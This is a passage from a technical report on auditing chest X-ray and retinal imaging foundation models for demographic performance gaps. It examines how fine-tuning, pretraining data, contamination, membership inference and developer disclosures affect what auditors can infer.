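The mix of subgroups in the fine-tuning data often matters little. Alloula and colleagues raised a subgroup's share of that data from 0 to 100% while keeping the total fixed. When they retrained only the last layer of a pleural effusion model on MIMIC-CXR, this lowered the subgroup's average loss by less than 0.001 for sex and race, 0.002 for age and 0.011 for the type of x-ray procedure. The effects were larger when they fine-tuned every layer, and about ten times as large when they trained from scratch.

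Their explanation is that a subgroup needs its own training examples only if the model represents it differently. They prove a version of this for a fixed encoder. Let ε be a limit on the total variation distance between two subgroups' embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two groups can have for any set of embeddings. If two heads differ only in the mixture of patients they trained on, then for each subgroup a

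|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc is balanced accuracy. If the groups' embeddings are nearly identical, the mixture can change a subgroup's accuracy by little more than it changes everyone's.

The guarantee is not very useful for medical foundation models. Sex can be read almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings, so ε must be close to 1. The guarantee then limits the difference in accuracy to about 2, which rules out nothing because accuracies can differ by at most 1. In their experiments, the team instead measured the distance separately for each number in the embedding and took the average, which can be much smaller than the distance in the theorem. That average predicted sensitivity to the mixture fairly well, but the support for it is experimental rather than theoretical.

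In two foundation models, CheXagent and a version of RAD-DINO, balancing the adaptation data by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. An auditor with feature access could calculate the same distances for a closed encoder before anyone fine-tunes it. A small distance would suggest that rebalancing the data won't help much, but the model could still perform worse for one group.

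### Fine-tuning without the weights

An outside auditor can't fine-tune a closed encoder directly, but there are two partial substitutes.

The developer may offer fine-tuning as a service, as Microsoft does for MedImageInsight Premium and CxrReportGen Premium. If the service returns numerical scores, the auditor could use ρ and D to repeat much of Sharma's comparison. The auditor would train a linear head on the original embeddings, have the developer fine-tune the encoder on the same patients, and compare the two models on patients not used to train either one. Repeating the fine-tuning several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

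This works only if the service starts from the same version of the model that produced the embeddings and treats an auditor's job like any other customer's. The auditor may not know which layers the service updates or whether it rebalances the data first. If the gap widens, the cause could be the encoder, the auditor's data or the developer's settings. A hospital that plans to use the same service may not need to know which, since it would get the same settings, but it should test with its own patients' data. The auditor also may not be allowed to upload the data. MIMIC-CXR, for example, requires a signed data use agreement, and an auditor would have to check whether it allows uploads to a company's cloud.

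The other substitute is to fine-tune an open model in place of the closed one. This gives the auditor full control and can require little compute, since each of Sharma's runs took under an hour on a single GPU. But the auditor has to assume that the closed model would respond to fine-tuning in the same way.

That assumption has more support for frozen encoders than for fine-tuned ones. Lotfinia and colleagues found similar racial gaps across 32 frozen encoders on chest radiographs, and Kim and colleagues found almost the same ranking of attributes by dependence across six frozen encoders. Among fine-tuned models, GLoRIA and MedCLIP seemed to change in opposite directions, as did EVA-X and DINOv3. Some of this disagreement may be noise from small test sets and single training runs. Still, an auditor using DINOv3 as a stand-in for EVA-X would have predicted the wrong direction for the effect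 of adding labelled data.

A stand-in with the same architecture and similar pretraining is probably a better choice, and the open version of MedImageInsight is the obvious stand-in for Premium. The auditor can first run the same frozen-feature audit on both models. If the results differ, the open model is a poor guide to the closed one. Matching results strengthen the case for the stand-in, but the two models could still behave differently after fine-tuning. Using several stand-ins would at least give a range of plausible outcomes.

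### Choosing an audit

| Audit | Question | Access and cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, small head | How well does a classifier built on these embeddings work for each group? | Feature access; cheap and easy to repeat | Applying the result to a fine-tuned product, or blaming pretraining for a gap that comes from the head's training data |
| Frozen encoder, head on several layers | Do the gaps depend on which features the head uses? | Usually weight access; moderate | Assuming that the head with the best accuracy, or the least readable race, has the smallest gaps |
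| Fine-tuning the model itself | What does this adaptation do to accuracy, gaps and reliance on age or sex? | Weight access; from under an hour on one GPU to much more, times the number of seeds | Treating one run on one dataset as a property of the model |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | What would a customer of this service get? | Permission to upload data, plus the developer's fees | Mistaking the effect of hidden settings or a new model version for the effect of the data |
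| Fine-tuning an open stand-in | What could happen when someone fine-tunes a model of this kind? | No access to the closed model; similar computing cost to fine-tuning the model itself | Assuming that the closed model would change in the same direction |

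## Can the behaviour of an adapted model reveal the effects of pretraining?

An auditor who has found a gap, in a frozen model or a fine-tuned one, will usually want to know whether the developer's pretraining caused it. The measured gap depends on at least five things:

gap = f(pretraining data, pretraining objective, adaptation, threshold, test set)

An outsider can change the head, threshold and test set and see how the gap responds, but only the developer can change the pretraining data and objective. If the gap persists through every change the auditor tries, the encoder is the most likely source, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the data or the objective is responsible. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same observations, so collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

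### Two histories, one gap

Suppose that two numbers, u and v, capture everything in a radiograph that matters for detecting pleural effusion. The first, u, measures signs of the disease in everyone and has a variance of about 1.3 in both group A and group B. The second, v, measures extra signs that appear only in group B, and it depends on the image's contrast. It is constant in group A and has a variance of 5 in group B, with the same average in both. The encoder has limited capacity, so it keeps a number only if its variance in the pretraining data is above 1.

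| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining images from group B | 10% | 50% |
| Variance of v in those images | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Must the embedding ignore contrast? | No | Yes |
| What the encoder outputs | u | u |
| TPR, group A (at an FPR of 0.20) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR, group B (at an FPR of 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| What would help group B | More images from group B | A different objective |

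In the first history, the developer used so few images from group B that the encoder drops v. In the second, the developer used plenty of them, but also altered the contrast of each image at random and trained the encoder to give the same embedding regardless of contrast. Developers often do this to make encoders robust, but here it forces the encoder to drop v.

Both histories end in the same encoder, so every head, threshold and test set will give the same results for both. Weight access wouldn't help either, because the weights would be identical. The developer still needs to know which history is true, since adding images from group B would fix the problem under the first history and do nothing under the second.

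In practice, different pretraining histories rarely produce exactly the same encoder, so an auditor might be able to distinguish them by testing other diseases or attributes. But the auditor would first have to know what each history tends to produce, which requires experiments on encoders whose histories are known.

### Did Indian radiographs cause the gap in Google's encoder?

Glocker and colleagues' conjecture about Google's Indian radiographs implies that the racial gaps would have been smaller if Google had used the same method with fewer of those images. Nobody outside Google could test this. The training objective, the small number of Black patients in the data used to train the heads, or the camera positions in the test set could explain the gaps just as well.

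The conjecture is also incomplete. A mostly Indian dataset contains few White patients as well as few Black patients, so the Indian share alone doesn't explain why the model did better for White patients. The American part of the data might explain it if most of those patients were White, because the encoder would then have seen many more White patients than Black ones. In that case the problem would be the mix of American patients, and removing the Indian images wouldn't solve it.

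To test the conjecture properly, someone would have to pretrain two encoders in the same way, one with the Indian images and one without. No one seems to have done this, but researchers have run similar experiments on the racial mix of pretraining data.

### Encoders with known histories

Besides testing public encoders, Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 of their own. They started from two sizes of DINOv3, the general-purpose encoder, and continued training on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. They trained some encoders on all 180,300 training images and others on a race-balanced subset with 5,576 images from each of five categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and other).

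They also varied the pretraining objective. One version learned to recognise two altered copies of a radiograph as the same image, another to predict 13 findings, and a third to match radiographs to their reports. For some of the report-trained encoders, they deleted words about race, sex and age from the reports, or added a sentence stating all three. They also included an untrained encoder with random weights.

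Each of the 23 encoders got 13 heads, one per finding, for a total of 299 models. The procedure for the heads, thresholds and test patients was the same throughout, so only the encoder's history changed. The table shows racial gaps in false positive rate, averaged over the Boston and Stanford hospitals.

| What the encoder learned from | Models | Models with a significant gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
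| MIMIC-CXR with its natural racial mix | 156 | 146 | 0.089 |
| Race-balanced subset | 78 | 75 | 0.096 |
| Reports without demographic terms | 26 | 25 | 0.092 |
| Reports that state race, sex and age band | 26 | 26 | 0.102 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 13 | 13 | 0.093 |

Balancing the pretraining data didn't shrink the gap. An auditor given any one of these encoders and told nothing about its history would have found a gap of roughly nine percentage points and might well have blamed the training data.

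Pretraining isn't necessary for a gap of this size, since the encoder with random weights had one too. The most likely sources are what all the models shared: the patients used to train the heads, the single threshold and the test patients. This doesn't quite prove that pretraining contributed nothing in the other 286 models. The heads on random weights probably separated sick from healthy patients less well, and in that case the same gap in false positives can come from a different shift in scores.

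The team also compared pairs of encoders on all test patients together. Switching from natural to balanced data significantly changed the racial gap in false positives in 15 of 78 pairs. The gap widened in seven of these and narrowed in eight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that balancing generally helps. Changing the objective mattered more, with significant changes in 19 to 30 of 52 pairs, depending on which two objectives the team compared. The median change was 0.041, about three times the usual spread between repeated runs of the same recipe.

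Report-trained encoders had the smaller gap in 51 of the 54 significant comparisons that involved them. They were also more accurate overall, with a median AUROC advantage of more than 0.04 over each of the other two types. But the pairs were tested on data pooled across hospitals, so an encoder could have narrowed the apparent racial gap partly by treating images from Boston and Stanford more alike.

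Editing the reports had no significant effect in any of 52 pairs. The median gap was slightly higher (0.102) for encoders that read a description such as "Black woman aged 40 to 59" next to each image. That is the direction one would expect if such text made encoders rely more on demographics, but the difference could easily be chance.

These experiments have several limits as evidence about closed models:

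- The team froze every encoder before training the heads, so the results may not hold after fine-tuning.
- All the chest radiographs used for pretraining came from one Boston hospital, which also supplied many of the test patients.
- The largest pretraining set was less than a quarter the size of Google's.
- The balanced subset had only 27,880 images, so balancing also meant using 85% fewer images. A benefit from balance could have cancelled out a cost from having less data.
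- Every pretrained encoder began as DINOv3, which had already learned from a very large collection of general images. A developer who starts from random weights might find that the medical data matter more.

### London and Shanghai

The clearest evidence that pretraining data can affect subgroup performance comes from retinal imaging. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder on patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on people from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. Each encoder learned from 904,170 retinal photographs, with the same architecture, settings and amount of computation. They did this twice, once with the objective of filling in masked parts of the image and once with DINOv2's method.

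| | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 69 | 47 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 46% White, 19% Asian, 9% Black, the rest mixed, other or unknown | All Chinese |
| Have diabetic retinopathy | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| Where the photographs came from | An eye hospital | Community screening |

Overall, the two cohorts produced about equally good encoders. On tasks with Shanghai patients, none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. On tasks with London patients, the London encoder did significantly better in three of 12, all of them predictions of stroke.

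The team then looked at subgroups, using 10,014 photographs from Moorfields. The Shanghai encoder was consistently better than the London encoder for people under 40 and worse for those over 70. With linear heads trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, its AUROC was 0.073 higher in the young group and 0.047 lower in the old group. Replacing one pretraining cohort with the other therefore changed the difference in AUROC between young and old by 0.12. The two encoders performed about equally well for people aged 40 to 70, who were common in both cohorts.

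Sex and ethnicity showed no such pattern. In one comparison, the encoder pretrained only on eye images from Chinese patients was better by 0.111 at detecting diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, in White patients. In another, the London encoder did better for Asian patients. The Shanghai cohort had fewer women, but its encoder sometimes did better for them.

This design avoids much of the identification problem, because the objective, adaptation and test set were the same for both encoders. But the Shanghai and London data differed in much more than age, since the cameras were different and London's patients were much sicker. Cameras alone seem an unlikely explanation, because all the test photographs in the subgroup analysis came from London, which should have favoured the London encoder at every age.

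The health of the two cohorts is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the health of the people in the pretraining data seems to matter for electrocardiograms. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) reports that encoders pretrained on hospital patients outperformed encoders pretrained on larger but healthier populations.

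Zhou and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age with artificial images. They trained an image generator on 200,000 photographs of Shanghai residents under 40, used it to make 300,000 new ones, and replaced a third of the London photographs with them. The resulting encoder detected diabetic retinopathy in young patients significantly better than the London encoder did, both with a linear head and after fine-tuning. This supports the age explanation, but the artificial photographs presumably also reflected Shanghai's cameras and population.

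The significance tests also make the differences between encoders look more certain than they are. They compare five adaptation runs of each encoder, so they don't account for chance in the pretraining or in the choice of test patients. A second London encoder, trained on a different sample from Moorfields, would have shown how much two encoders can differ for no demographic reason.

Zhou and colleagues think age mattered because it visibly changes the retina. Even among Asian women alone, the branching pattern of the blood vessels differed between age groups. Ethnic groups showed no significant differences in branching after similar controls. If this explanation is right, the results for sex may not carry over to chest radiographs, where sex is plainly visible.

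These results are compatible with those of Lotfinia and colleagues, who varied the racial mix of the pretraining data but not the ages. In both studies, changing the racial or ethnic mix had no consistent effect. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), however, suggests that the demographic mix can matter. It pretrained a disease classifier on artificial images with equal numbers from each demographic subgroup, then fine-tuned it on real ones. For the worst-served subgroup, the classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) was 0.32 higher than that of a model trained on rebalanced real data. Pretraining on artificial images that copied the real demographic mix worked less well than using balanced ones.

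The same study shows how much the training procedure can matter when the images barely change. A model trained on a mix of 40,000 artificial images and 500 real ones scored 0.157 on the worst-served subgroup. When the model learned from the artificial images first and then from 585 real ones, it scored 0.524 on that subgroup. An outsider who knew exactly which images the developer had used, but not the order, could still have badly misjudged the gap.

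### Biases that survive adaptation

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether biases carry over from pretraining in language models. They found that reducing stereotypes in a model before fine-tuning it as a classifier did little to reduce the classifier's discrimination. Pretraining still had some influence, however, and simple changes to how often words appeared together in the fine-tuning data had no useful effect on a pretrained model.

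The same year, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, showed that image models can keep biases from pretraining, and explained why with a simple linear classifier. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y)x

where x is a training image and y is its label. Every update therefore points along some training image. If a feature is absent from all of the fine-tuning images, the weights for that feature never change, and the model keeps whatever it learned about it before.

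To test this in real networks, they added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a pretraining set, so that the network would associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to new tasks whose training images had no squares. Adding a square to a test image still made the adapted models more likely to get it wrong. The effect was weaker after full fine-tuning than with a frozen encoder. Scattering squares at random through the new training images removed the effect after full fine-tuning but not with a frozen encoder.

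Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to the square, but the adapted model's sensitivity had no clear relation to how many of the pictures had it. Auditors who measure the size of a bias in an adapted model may therefore learn very little about how common that bias was in the pretraining data.

Still, the method can show that a bias came from pretraining. Salman and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and adapted it to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images that has no category for tennis balls. Overlaying a yellow circle on the test images shifted the adapted model's answers, but not those of a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images couldn't have taught the adapted model to react to the circle, so it must have learned to do so in pretraining.

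Demographic attributes are harder to test this way because nearly every medical dataset contains both men and women. But an auditor can deliberately leave one group out of the adaptation data. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on face photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. They then adapted it to judge age using only women's faces, half of them old. The adapted network was still more likely to call a man old.

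An auditor with access to a closed encoder's features could test for effects of pretraining by training a disease head on women only and checking whether its scores for men are too high or too low. The head could not have learned a link between sex and disease from its own training data. But men's chests look different from women's, so even an encoder with random weights might shift men's scores, and the auditor would need to test such an encoder as a control. If only the closed encoder produced the shift, pretraining would be the likely cause, but the test wouldn't show whether the pretraining data or the pretraining objective was responsible.

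*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) studied this question using chest radiographs. The team fully fine-tuned six encoders, three pretrained on everyday photographs and three on medical images, on the CheXpert images that Glocker and colleagues had used. The medical encoders were more accurate but had wider gaps. Combining the predictions of the models in each category gave the following results:

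| | Everyday photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.804 | 0.816 |
| Gap between the sexes | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gap between racial groups | 0.029 | 0.031 |

Khan and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on data with equal numbers from each racial group to separate its effects from those of pretraining. The medical encoders still had wider gaps in most cases, and the team concluded that the remaining bias came mainly from pretraining.

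That conclusion goes too far, because everyday photographs and radiographs differ in almost every way and the comparison can't show that patient demographics were responsible. The team also fine-tuned most of the medical encoders for half as many passes through the data. The team gave no confidence intervals, although the racial gaps in the table are no larger than the 0.033 that Lotfinia and colleagues would expect by chance in their CheXpert test set.

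Khan and colleagues' most useful comparison is probably the one that changed only the amount of medical data. Pretraining on two chest X-ray datasets instead of only the smaller one narrowed the racial gap from 0.031 to 0.028 and the gap between the sexes from 0.016 to 0.013. These changes are small and, again, reported without confidence intervals.

It is hard to isolate the effect of pretraining by comparing ready-made encoders, because they differ in several ways at once. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues found that their encoders responded in opposite ways to the age mix of the fine-tuning data, but they say the differences can't be attributed to pretraining or architecture alone.

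### Test images the model has already seen

Hidden pretraining data can also distort the audit. If a model was pretrained on the auditor's test images, it may do better on them than on images from new patients, a problem called contamination.

Microsoft has published the list of images it used to pretrain RAD-DINO. Lotfinia and colleagues compared this list with their own chest X-ray test set and found 114,625 of their 125,992 test images (91%) on it.

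| Test images from | Total | On RAD-DINO's list |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 44,636 | 40,828 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 29,318 | 29,318 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (US) | 25,596 | 25,596 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 22,045 | 18,883 |
| VinDr-CXR and VinDr-PCXR (Vietnam) | 4,397 | 0 |

RAD-DINO was pretrained on these images without disease labels, so it can't have memorised the diagnoses. It could still produce more informative embeddings for them than for new images. The overlap with the pretraining data often differs between groups, so this could change the measured gaps between them. If an audit compared Spanish patients with Vietnamese ones, most of the Spanish patients' images would have been used in pretraining and none of the Vietnamese patients' images would, so an auditor might mistake the effect of pretraining for a demographic gap.

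The contamination doesn't seem to have affected the main result here. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their tests without RAD-DINO and without another encoder trained on the same four datasets, but with labels. Racial gaps in false positives within hospitals were still significant in 89 of the remaining 91 models.

They could check only because Microsoft had published the list. Without it, an outsider could not have matched the images one by one. The public datasets that record race are also the ones a developer is likely to have used. An auditor of a closed model can reduce this risk by testing on radiographs taken after the developer finished training, or on images from a hospital that has never shared its data.

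### Inferring who was in the training data

Some techniques are designed to recover facts about hidden training data from a model's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular patient's record. It relies on models being slightly more confident about records they were trained on.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this works for individual patients. For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 disease classifiers, each on a random half of the patients. For every record, they compared the confidence of the classifiers that had seen it with the confidence of those that hadn't. The attack's AUROC for that record is

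θ = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of confidence (on a log-odds scale) among classifiers that had seen the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for those that hadn't, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. If the averages are equal, θ is 0.5 and the attack is no better than guessing.

Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but it was nearly perfect for a few patients. Larger models were much more vulnerable. On a set of skin photographs, no patients had a θ of at least 0.95 with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a much larger one.

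An auditor could try to estimate the demographic mix of a closed model's training data by running the attack on many patients and counting the hits in each group, but the estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. The auditor can test only patients whose records are already available, and those may be a small or unrepresentative part of the training set. The attack also works better on some groups than others. In a set of emergency department records, Knolle and colleagues found that the share of records from Black patients was 31% higher among the most vulnerable 1% than in the data as a whole, and the share from patients on Medicaid was 126% higher.

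Suppose that 900 White and 100 Black patients in the auditor's files were in the training data, and the attack identifies 1% of the White patients and 2% of the Black ones, with no false alarms. It would find nine White and two Black patients, so the auditor would estimate that 18% of the group were Black, when the true figure is 10%.

Detecting whether the developer used a whole dataset is easier, because a signal too weak to identify one patient can become clear over thousands of records. Knolle and colleagues attacked two open chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR, with the help of one other model trained on Spanish radiographs. The attack distinguished images from the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.61 for the CheXpert classifier and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR classifier. But the images each classifier had seen came from a different hospital than those it hadn't,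 so part of this success may reflect differences between the hospitals. A more convincing test would compare older and newer images from the same hospital.

Property inference estimates a feature of the whole training set, such as the share of women. Investigators usually train many models on datasets with different shares, learn how their outputs differ, and look for the same differences in the target model. The identification problem arises again here, because an investigator who guesses the developer's objective wrongly could mistake a difference caused by the objective for a difference in the share of women. The method also fails if the share has too little effect on the outputs. The racial gaps in false positives that Lotfinia and colleagues measured would be useless here, since they were about the same for natural and balanced data.

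Medical models add a further complication because an encoder and its head may have learned from different patients. Askari and Golnari used the same attack on heads trained on frozen embeddings. With RAD-DINO and CheXpert patients, the attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear head and 0.907 against a large MLP trained for 30 passes through the data. When they trained the same MLP for only five passes, the AUROC was again 0.694. The encoder and its pretraining data were the same in all three cases, so the difference came entirely from how they trained the head.

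RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert, so the encoder had probably been trained on all of the patients, whether or not the heads had. The attack therefore couldn't have been detecting RAD-DINO's pretraining data. Askari and Golnari caution that leakage from the encoder itself may follow a different pattern.

This attack compares a model's confidence in a disease, so it doesn't apply directly to an encoder that returns only embeddings. It does apply to a finished product that returns disease scores, but the developer may have trained the encoder on one set of patients and the head on another. Even a near-certain hit would show only that the developer trained some part of the product on that patient's record, and that part is often more likely to be the head.

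## What would wider access or disclosure add?

A developer could directly answer many questions that outsiders can only make inferences about. Google's chest X-ray encoder is a good case for judging the value of each kind of disclosure, because Google has released a good deal about it since the 2022 audit but withheld other information.

### What Google has released so far

Google released the weights of CXR Foundation on 25 November 2024. According to Google's *CXR Foundation model card*, anyone who accepts the terms gets immediate access. Thelin and Kirmizibayrak (2024) explained in *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* that users of the hosted service had asked for the weights, some because their data couldn't leave their institution and others because they wanted to build tools for clinical care. An earlier Google release, which PhysioNet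 (2023) announced in April 2023, was of a different chest X-ray model, REMEDIS.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) allow an auditor to copy, modify (including fine-tune) and redistribute the models. They forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google ends the agreement, the auditor has to delete every copy. Google's *Frequently asked questions* call the models open-weight rather than open-source because some of the code that produced the weights remains private.

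The released encoder differs from the one the Imperial team audited. In their 2024 technical report, Kiraly and colleagues list the original model and two successors, ELIXR-C and ELIXR-B, under the name CXR Foundation. The model card describes only embeddings from the successors. By December 2025 Google had also closed its research endpoints, so outsiders seem unable to run a new radiograph through the original.

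Researchers can still get some of the original encoder's output. For *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) ran version 1.0 on MIMIC-CXR and deposited the results, 4,096 numbers per image, for researchers who complete the required training and sign a data use agreement. These embeddings have one advantage over the new weights, because the original encoder was trained on radiographs from India and Illinois, while the released version's training data included the Boston images in MIMIC-CXR.

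### Demographic counts

The model card gives no demographics, but it links to a paper that gives some. *ELIXR* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the three training sets as follows.

| | India | Illinois | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 348,335 | 12,988 | 60,523 |
| Images | 485,082 | 165,182 | 243,324 |
| Age, middle half of patients | 35 to 58 | 48 to 71 | 43 to 72 |
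| Women | 38.5% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Images with pleural effusion | 1,228 | 33,280 | 57,721 |
| Images with an enlarged heart | 1,115 | 17,001 | 47,673 |
| Race | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The conjecture about Indian radiographs looks different given that 96% of the images with an effusion in the two private sets came from Illinois. The original encoder trained on a larger Indian set than the one counted here, but if effusions were as rare in it, the encoder learned what an effusion looks like mostly from fewer than 13,000 patients at one American medical centre. The racial mix of those patients would be more useful than the Indian share of the total for explaining the gap between Black and White patients on effusion.

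The counts also show that most findings were far rarer in the Indian images, and that about two thirds of the Illinois images were front-to-back views, against 16.5% of the Indian ones. These differences suggest an explanation that the totals alone would not. An encoder trained to separate normal from abnormal radiographs could have improved its guesses by recognising the hospital or the view. Whether it did is unknown, and Google hasn't published the share of images labelled normal at each site.

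Fuller counts would have to be joint, such as the number of images from Black women with an effusion at each hospital. Separate totals for sex, race and disease can't show whether the encoder was trained on images of many sick women or mostly healthy ones. The counts should cover both images and patients, since the Illinois group makes up 3% of the patients in the table but 18% of the images.

Someone would also need to check the disclosures. In the table Xu and colleagues published, the front-to-back and back-to-front views from India add up to 705,693, but the set has only 485,082 images. The higher number fits the "over 700,000" Indian images that Glocker and colleagues reported for the original encoder, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the data.

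Google may not have the racial counts. Queiroz and colleagues note that legal, ethical and practical constraints often make demographic data unavailable, and Indian hospitals have little reason to record American racial categories. MIMIC-CXR does record race, so an auditor can count those patients without Google's help. The Illinois set is therefore the most useful one for Google to describe.

Even perfect counts of patients by race would show only whether the data were imbalanced, not whether the imbalance caused the effusion gap. If 90% of the Illinois patients turned out to be White, imbalance would be a more plausible cause. But when Lotfinia and colleagues balanced their pretraining data by race, the gaps stayed much the same.

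### A list of source datasets

A list of a model's training datasets mainly helps auditors avoid testing it on images it has already seen. MIMIC-CXR is on Google's list, so it is a risky test set for the released encoder. Xu and colleagues used two other public sets, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, only for evaluation, so those look safer.

Published accounts of ELIXR-B's training data conflict. Xu and colleagues say that the model trained only on MIMIC-CXR, but Kiraly and colleagues write that it learned from more than a million radiographs from five hospitals in India and four in the US. The four US hospitals in the ELIXR study were one in Illinois, one in Boston, and the two that supplied its test sets, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. Taken literally, then, Kiraly and colleagues' description would put both test sets in the training data. They probably described the study's whole collection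 by mistake, but Google also updated the model in August 2024, a year after the ELIXR paper, and could have added data then. Anyone who wants to repeat the Imperial audit on ELIXR-B needs to know whether the model trained on CheXpert, because the audit used that dataset.

Naming a dataset also does not identify which of its images the developer used. Xu and colleagues say they trained on the training portion of MIMIC-CXR, while the model card names the dataset without mentioning a split. An image-by-image list, like the one Microsoft published for RAD-DINO, would show whether any images from the official test portion were used in training, but not how any of the images affected the encoder.

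### Checkpoints and earlier layers

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves partway through training. Google trained the original encoder in two stages, first on general images and then on normal and abnormal radiographs. It then added a third stage, which trained ELIXR-C on radiographs paired with their reports. For ELIXR-B, Google froze the ELIXR-C encoder and trained another network on top of it.

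With a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, an auditor could train the same effusion head on each one and see at which stage the gap between Black and White patients appears. If the gap were already there after training on general images, the demographics of the radiographs couldn't have caused it. If it appeared in the second stage, the auditor would still have to work out whether that stage's data or its objective caused it, since both were new. The third stage has the same problem, because it introduced MIMIC-CXR and the reports together.

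Auditors can already run a rough version of this test by embedding MIMIC-CXR with the released weights and comparing the results with the stored embeddings from version 1.0. The comparison would be uneven because the released encoder, unlike the original, was trained on those images. Its output is also larger, at 32 lists of 768 numbers (24,576 in all), so a linear head would have six times as many weights to learn. Reducing both sets of embeddings to the same size would fix the size difference but not the difference in training data.

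Auditors could use embeddings from earlier layers to check whether the encoder lost information on the way to its final output. Suppose a head trained on the final embedding misses more effusions in Black patients, but a head of the same size trained on an earlier layer doesn't. The radiographs must contain the signs, and the later layers must discard them or make them harder to use. If no layer helps, the images, the labels or the patients used to train the head become more likely explanations. A developer could provide earlier layers' embeddings through an endpoint without releasing the weights, although the extra output would probably make it easier for a competitor to train an imitation.

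### Full weights

An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the model, and so can now test whether freezing the encoder explains part of the disparity that Glocker and colleagues found. The auditor would fine-tune every layer of the released encoder on the same 76,205 CheXpert radiographs and check whether the effusion gap shrinks towards the baseline's. The result would apply to the successor and only suggest what might be true of the 2022 model.

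Access to the weights also makes an audit repeatable, since the auditor's copy doesn't change when the developer updates a service. A hospital can test the model on patient images it isn't allowed to upload. But different training histories can produce the same weights, so Google's release did little to explain the origin of the gap.

### Paired models

To test the conjecture about the Indian radiographs, a developer could pretrain one encoder with them and one without. These radiographs make up three quarters of the images in the two private sets, so the second encoder would also have far less data. A third encoder, pretrained on as few images as the second but with Indian radiographs among them, would control for that difference.

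| Encoder | Pretraining images | Compare with | Shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 165,000 from Illinois | B | Where the images come from |
| B | 165,000 drawn at random from both sets | C | The amount of data |
| C | All 650,000 from both sets | | |

The developer would need to train each encoder several times from different random seeds. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference between A and B was larger than the difference between two runs of A.

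Even this experiment would not isolate race, because swapping Indian patients for Illinois patients also changes their ages, their scanners and how ill they are. The developer could try to match the two groups on disease, but with only 1,228 effusion images from India, there wouldn't be many to match. The experiment could establish whether including the Indian data, with all its differences, widened the gap under this training recipe, which the developer needs to know when deciding what to train on next time.

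Pretraining would take considerable but not prohibitive compute. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 encoders, though on less data and starting from an existing general-purpose model. Google could train the auditor's heads on A, B and C and publish the error rates without releasing the encoders.

### The argument over secrecy

Glocker and colleagues concluded that foundation models for critical uses such as clinical decisions "need to be fully accessible and transparent". Their own audit is the best support for this, since it stalled because they lacked details about the training data. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that access to weights lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it, and that documentation and data help them design better-targeted tests and scrutinise how the developer built the system.

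Kiraly, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models* that an embedding should keep as much of the original information as possible, including sensitive attributes. They say attempts to strip these out produce a "veneer of technical neutrality" while the finished system may still be biased or work badly. They want a diverse team to evaluate each finished model on a cohort that represents all the patients it is meant for.

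This is right about detection, since a hospital can find out whether its effusion detector misses more disease in Black patients without knowing anything about pretraining. The case for disclosure is stronger once the hospital has found a gap. It then has to decide whether to collect more data, relabel what it has or switch to another encoder, and the developer holds much of the evidence needed for that decision.

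Developers have several reasons for withholding things, and they don't apply equally to everything an auditor might ask for.

Data contracts are probably the hardest to get around. Kiraly and colleagues explain that the terms of some datasets prohibit releasing models trained on them, and that a hosted endpoint can let researchers use such a model without breaking those terms. This is a reason to withhold weights, checkpoints and perhaps the names of hospitals, but a weaker reason to withhold a table of ages.

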